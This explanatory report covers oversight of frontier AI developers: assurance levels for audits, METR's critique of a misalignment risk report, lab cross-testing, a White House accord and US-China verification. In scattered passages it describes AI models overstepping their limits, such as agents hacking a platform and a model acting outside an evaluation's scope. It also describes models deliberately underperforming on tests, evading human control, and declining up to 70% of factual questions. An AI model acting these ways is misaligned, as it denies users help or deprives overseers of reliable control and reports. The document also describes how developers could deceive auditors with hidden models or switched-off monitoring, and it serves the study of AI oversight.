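Frontier developers also invite private reviewers, including hired firms, non-profit research groups and, in 2025, a direct competitor. Rivals have one less reason to distrust these reviewers because they do not belong to a government. But like government testers, they depend on the developer for access, and some also depend on it for money.

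### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" of an AI company can range from a few days of testing one chatbot to a search of the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if developers followed its advice.

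| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Something about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
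| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | How the company handles the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every model that its own engineers use. At level 1, an auditor might test the monitoring on one model and accept the company's word about the others. At level 2, an auditor could also read internal records and interview engineers, and might discover a team that had switched the monitoring off. Neither auditor would be likely to find a model that the company had left out of its records and told staff not to mention. To rule that out, auditors would need evidence that the company could not tamper with, such as an independent record of what its computers did. Only level 4 is meant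 to provide that assurance, so a rival that suspects deceit should treat a good result at any lower level as incomplete.

Brundage and colleagues placed even the best current practice at level 1 for several reasons. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it usually negotiates a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Readers often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

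The higher levels would require access to things developers guard closely, including the inner workings of models, training methods and the allocation of computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. A sceptical reader would then have to trust the AI that wrote the summary, which may be hard if the company under audit built it.

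A correct audit conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when an assumption fails. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the related problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

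### What a critical review would prove

In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

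METR therefore criticised a company whose cooperation it would probably need again. This is good evidence that a private reviewer can be blunt in public, but weak evidence of how often reviewers are, because outsiders don't see the reviews that developers kept private or know which reviews they chose not to invite. INPO was not blunt in public until after the Peach Bottom shutdown.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but its agreement should reassure a rival much less than its criticism should worry one, because METR was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have missed a high risk half the time, a finding of low risk would be at most twice as likely when the risk was low as when it was high. The finding could then raise a reader's probability that the risk was low from 0.5 to no more than 0.67.

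The finding also depends on the models' limited abilities, so it should lapse as the models improve. A power plant with poor turbine brakes might be safe at a tenth of full speed, but nobody should rely on that finding after the operator speeds it up.

The reviewer might also report that the developer's monitoring looked weaker in examples left out of the public version than in the published evidence. Outsiders could not check those examples or tell how much weaker the monitoring was, but they would learn that the missing evidence was unfavourable, which they could not tell from an unexplained redaction. If the developer supplied the examples, the reviewer might not know whether there were worse ones.

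### Who controls what reviewers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside reviewers publish their main findings without company editing. In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies were privately asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. One of these sources said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

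The companies worried mainly that reviewers working inside their offices might carry trade secrets to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the review teams and barring reviewers from working at two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, but both measures have drawbacks. Engineers may say less to a reviewer when company staff are watching, and a reviewer confined to one company loses the chance to compare it with others. A reviewer with only one client also has more to lose by offending it.

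Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. This could prevent honest mistakes, but a new firm that wants to become a trusted one has a strong reason to please Anthropic. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking to approve entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, but lets reviewers say so when the cuts are large. Readers of a review of OpenAI would therefore have some warning that material was missing, but would not know what it was.

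Payment is a separate problem. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first evaluator to work inside the company. According to The Next Web's headline, Anthropic was paying Faculty and had itself said that this was not how it should work. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the conflict of interest, but the conflict remains. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when plants no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their readings.

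Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections against such conflicts. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. People would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or from a developer to an auditor. On payment, they call only for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay.

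### Competitors as testers

A competitor has the expertise to review an AI company's work and, unlike a friendly colleague, a commercial reason to find fault. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when a user's request conflicted with those instructions, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude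 models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is more convincing than its criticism of the other two models, because it had nothing obvious to gain by flattering a competitor's products. If a competitor would praise a sound model 60% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time, its praise would raise a reader's belief that the model is sound from 0.5 to 0.86. A favourable report in the earlier example of a review that the host steers would raise it to 0.58. But companies that test each other can also secretly agree to exchange praise, and if there is an even chance that they have, praise raises the belief only to 0.59. The mixed findings in 2025 count against such an agreement, although each company could admit a few faults that customers already knew about with little harm to itself.

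In 2026 the two companies discussed an agreement to formalize the practice. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* broke the news, and a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's commercial models for weaknesses and dangers through the programming interface that business customers use, without access to unreleased models. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

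The companies got as far as drafting contracts and then dropped the deal. Neither has publicly explained why. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, suggests three possible obstacles:

- **Trade secrets:** a competitor would learn where the model breaks.
- **Distillation:** the tester could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation.
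- **Liability:** if a company ignored a competitor's written warning and someone came to harm, the warning could be used against it in court.

Ehsan offers these reasons as commentary, not reporting. The proposed terms address some of them better than others. Any paying customer can already question a released model, so the tests would have exposed fewer secrets than an inspection of an unreleased one. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. Liability is harder to settle by contract, because an injured customer would not be a party to it. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar scheme, said a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability. He saw this as a strength of cross-testing, but a company's lawyers could see it as a reason to refuse.

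Even if the companies had signed, the tests would have come too late to stop a release. A foreign government would also have noticed that both testers were American. The two testers compete for customers, but they may share an interest in persuading the world that American AI is safe.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American government, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its terms into law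 later.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.
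2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure the company deals with what they find.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing some of these things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

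The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance. As Stan noted, no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

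The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. They will also write those standards themselves. An auditor who checks only whether controls operate as the company intended could pass a weak control. Responsible Care's auditors faced the same problem.

The published terms give an outsider little to rely on:

| Question | Under the accord |
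|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company, since it does the hiring |
| Who receives the report? | A committee of the company's own board |
| What must the company publish? | None of the four layers requires it to publish anything |
| What follows a bad audit? | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem, with no stated penalty if it doesn't |

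According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a company that misses a deadline also faces no clear penalty, and the "critical areas" the controls must cover remain undefined.

The accord could still improve practice. Directors who receive a written warning from an auditor can't later say they didn't know about the problem, and they may fear lawsuits from customers or shareholders if they ignore it. An engineer who has failed to get a fault fixed may then have more success with the board. But the fear of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely.

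A rival gains much less. It will be able to learn that a company has hired an auditor, but this is almost no evidence of whether the company is careful, since careful and careless companies have made the same promise and can keep it about as easily. The auditor's findings might be more informative, but the company doesn't have to release them. The accord does not specify an assurance level, and the level an audit reaches will depend on the access each company grants.

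A company's choice of auditor will provide some evidence of how careful it is. A company that hires a firm with a record of public criticism, and gives up the right to edit the firm's reports, takes a risk that a careless company might avoid. The Jerusalem Post's report on the December meeting does not name anyone hired under the accord. Anthropic might be able to meet the deadline with Faculty, which it appointed before signing the accord.

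### Who checks the auditors

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article whose headline alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has an interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells AI audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

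Trump has suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and that they are modelling the body on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers.

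FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without government backing, the new body would have to rely on its members' willingness to punish one another. The NRC's power to close a reactor backed up INPO's warnings, but Peach Bottom's managers still ignored them for more than two years.

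## What would have to be added for a rival state to credit an AI review

A foreign government might be able to check that a developer tested a particular model for hacking ability and now sells that same model, but it cannot check a claim as broad as "our models are safe". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into checkable claims. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published it on 24 November. The paper's twelve authors include American, Chinese and European researchers.

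Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation to discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, a government could rely on people with access to the developer, on mathematical proof, or on the chips and data centres that run the models. They see these approaches as complementary but caution that some methods are more mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. The paper is a sign that researchers from rival countries can discuss what would count as evidence, but it doesn't commit either government to provide any.

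Sending people would not be enough, because a model is harder to inspect than a store of uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

### What each addition would expose

The table lists changes that would make an invited AI review more convincing to a rival. Each would require the host to reveal something it may have good reason to protect.

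| Addition | Doubt it would reduce | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers named by the rival | Friendly reviewers softened the report | Anything the reviewers see and remember |
| Reciprocal visits | The review is a cover for one-sided spying | Both countries' progress and weak points |
| Tests chosen by the reader | The host picked tests it knew its model would pass | The model's abilities, and what the reader fears |
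| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | The host submitted a tamer model | When and how heavily the host uses the model |
| A standing right to return | The host was careful only during the visit | Unfinished models and everyday security |
| An agreed response to refusal | The host can avoid a bad result at no cost | Which projects the host most wants to hide |

Washington would probably refuse to let reviewers named by Beijing spend weeks inside an American developer. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. A more realistic arrangement might let Beijing choose from a list of third-country experts whom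 the developer had already vetted. It would have to limit how many names the developer could strike out, because otherwise the developer could remove everyone likely to be critical.

Reciprocal visits would expose both countries, and either could stop hosting if the other abused its access. In July 2026, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials expected safety talks to give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Americans a reason to attend and Chinese officials a reason to be wary. Even an equal number of visits would not carry equal risk, because American developers are somewhat ahead and a visitor could learn more from them.

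A rival that chooses the tests could give away its own secrets. If it asks about a particular software flaw, the host learns that the rival knows about the flaw. Cryptography could protect both sides to some extent. Lawfare describes techniques that would let a host run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to a rival without revealing anything else. Similar techniques could, in principle, hide the rival's questions from the host. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that some recent Nvidia chips already allow this on a limited scale for less sensitive computations. The most sensitive ones would require serious investment in data centre security.

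Even a well-protected test can mislead if the model deliberately underperforms. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now demand, and proposes adding evidence from inside the model. Developers guard this evidence more closely than almost anything else, so they are most likely to refuse the stronger test.

To prove that the tested model is the one in use, the testers could record a digital fingerprint of its weights. The computers that serve customers would then have to show that they had loaded weights with the same fingerprint. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights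 or data.

Without this proof, a favourable report would reassure the rival much less. In the earlier worked example, a favourable report raised the rival's belief that the host was sound from 0.5 to 0.83 when the rival chose the scope. Suppose half of unsound hosts would secretly submit a different model, which would pass 95% of the time. An unsound host's overall chance of a favourable report then rises from 0.20 to 0.575, and the report raises the rival's belief only to 0.62, which removes most of the benefit of letting the rival choose the scope.

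A fingerprint has practical drawbacks. Any retraining changes it, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need constant retesting. The developer could also keep the same weights but switch off the safeguards around them. Chinese and American officials might also distrust certificates from each other's chips. Shih and colleagues consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, and those tools may have to come first.

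A fingerprint also cannot reveal a model on computers that the host has not declared, so those have to be found by other means. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites a single analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It says that active concealment needs more study, and it leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, includes protection for whistleblowers alongside technical methods. An employee might reveal a hidden project that no instrument would find, but employees can also lie, and those in secret military programmes face severe penalties for talking.

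### Where the invitation ends

A host can let its rival name reviewers, choose tests and confirm which model is in use, and still decline the next review. Letting the rival choose tests reduces the host's control over scope, but the host could first agree to tests that cover hacking and not military planning. Once reviewers have a right to return, the review is no longer invitation-based, because the host doesn't decide whether it takes place. The host consents once, as states do when they accept nuclear safeguards.

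The right to return is valuable because a developer can behave well for a fortnight while reviewers are present. Suppose a developer switches off its internal monitoring for one month each year, and reviewers visit unannounced in three randomly chosen months. If they always notice the lapse when they are there, they have a 25% chance of catching it in any year and about 68% over four years. Reviewers who come only by appointment might never catch it.

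As a compromise, the developer could invite reviewers for a fixed term, such as two years, and give up the right to turn them away during that time. The rival would still learn something from the developer's decision, because the developer would be free to refuse. The developer could also leave at the end of the term if the reviewers had misused what they saw.

Any right to return also needs an agreed response to refusal. *How to Catch a GPU* covers how to detect a violation but doesn't specify what should happen next. An agreement could allow each host two unexplained refusals a year, so that it can protect real secrets, and treat a third as a failed review. The host would have to use its refusals carefully, and the rival could stop guessing whether each one was innocent.

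Penalties are harder to design. The United States could offer to relax its restrictions on chip exports, but it tightened them on 16 November, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. If the restrictions stay in place regardless of how Chinese developers behave, they give Beijing no reason to open those developers to review. The penalty each government controls most directly is barring the other's reviewers from its own developers.

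Some researchers would skip invited review and make verification mandatory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to cap the size of AI training runs and curb dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties would not trust one another. Mandatory verification would resolve more of a rival's doubts than any invited review, but the two governments would first have to agree to limit a technology that both regard as vital.

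### Testing a rival's models without asking

The United States already examines some Chinese models without an invitation, because their developers publish the weights. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested the model's hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave each model a known software vulnerability and measured whether it could develop a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

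These tests have several of the features in the table. The testers chose the questions and can retest the same weights at any time, and Moonshot could not refuse. A low score is mildly reassuring to an American official who fears Chinese cyberattacks. But someone could retrain the model to hack better, and Moonshot may have a stronger unreleased one. The tests also provide little evidence of how carefully the company works.

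Chinese laboratories can download Kimi K3 too, so they could dispute the British and American findings with evidence of their own, but they could not repeat the whole comparison because the testers did not name the American models. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had embraced the model as evidence of Chinese innovation, while some Chinese developers were much less convinced of its quality. Those were reactions to the model, not to the foreign test. If officials in Beijing want to show that a Chinese model is improving, they may find a poor score from a rival more useful than a good one, because a later rise on the same test would be hard to dismiss.

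Uninvited testing is mostly open to the Americans, who can download the weights that Chinese companies publish. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can at best question them through the same services as customers, with the safeguards on. New Chinese export controls could make uninvited testing harder for the Americans too. China has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries cited the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, and said they would allow normal international exchanges. If the rules led Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, American testers would need an invitation.

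### Helping a rival without convincing it

A review may make a rival state safer even if it doesn't convince that state. If a model escapes its developer's control and attacks computers around the world, it can harm people in both China and the United States, whoever built it. China therefore benefits when an American developer fixes a fault, even if Chinese officials never believe the developer's report.

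Recent incidents involving American and Chinese models show that the danger is real. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

Suppose each country has a 2% chance a year of an AI accident that would seriously harm both. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 4%. If exchanging methods halves each country's risk, the total falls to about 2%, without either government having to trust the other's claims.

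Methods are also easier to share than findings. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. It calls this "AI safety in parallel", because each country strengthens its own safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable subjects for cooperation.

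A government can judge a rival's test by trying it on its own models. If an American test exposes a fault in a Chinese model, Chinese engineers can see the fault for themselves. A rival might supply a weak test to create false confidence, but the recipient can limit that risk by using the foreign test alongside its own.

### When the fear is cheating or a race

This argument works for accidents but not for deliberate harm. A government that suspects its rival of building a secret cyberweapon gains nothing when the rival learns to test it better, and good testing may even make the weapon more reliable. Exchanging methods could also help a cheating state learn which signs the other country looks for and train a model not to show them.

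Some tests are dangerous in themselves. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, may help someone design one. The two countries could more safely exchange general lessons, such as how long to test and how to spot a model that is deliberately underperforming, but this would probably reduce the risk less than sharing the tests.

A race can also cancel out the benefit of better testing. If testing halves the danger from each new model but both countries release models twice as often, the total danger stays about the same. Each government might prefer that both slow down but would fear slowing down alone. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described keeping America's lead over China as "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's Amodei has called for developers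 to slow down for safety but also believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

Governments in that position need evidence about each other's pace of AI development, which exchanging testing methods does not provide. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust. The claim is plausible for large training runs, which need huge data centres, but much less so for small improvements that a few researchers could make in secret.

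### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks so far have dealt more with accidents and methods than with proof. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

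After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House's uses the term "Super Intelligence". Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

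Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the channel would not require the countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. A government's warning about its own accident is fairly believable because it is embarrassing, but silence is harder to interpret. If the countries had agreed exactly which incidents to report, a concealed accident that later came to light would be strong evidence of bad faith. Without such a rule, the government could say it had not thought the incident serious enough to report.

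Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, pointed to this gap before the November talks. It called for a shared definition of serious risks and for rules on which incidents countries must report, how fast, and what should happen if they fail to do so. The call for consequences is notable coming from such an outlet, although the commentary does not commit the Chinese government.

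In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models before developers release them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this item, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange or explained who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert.

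Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods.

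The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described no way to check whether either side was keeping this promise. Outsiders would find that very hard, since a weapon that fires by itself can look the same from a distance as one an officer controls.

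On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing this would be useful even if the governments don't trust each other. Each could require its own developers to run a common set of tests and publish how they ran them, without admitting a foreign inspector. Each government would still have to take the other's scores on trust, but it could see which tests its rival had left out.

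Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told The Straits Times that companies are also missing from the arrangement. They run the models and would usually be the first to notice an accident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would include industry representatives and have the two countries consult after an incident and review what happened. Such a review might be easier to start than a routine visit to a developer, because the host would already have admitted that something went wrong.

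Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
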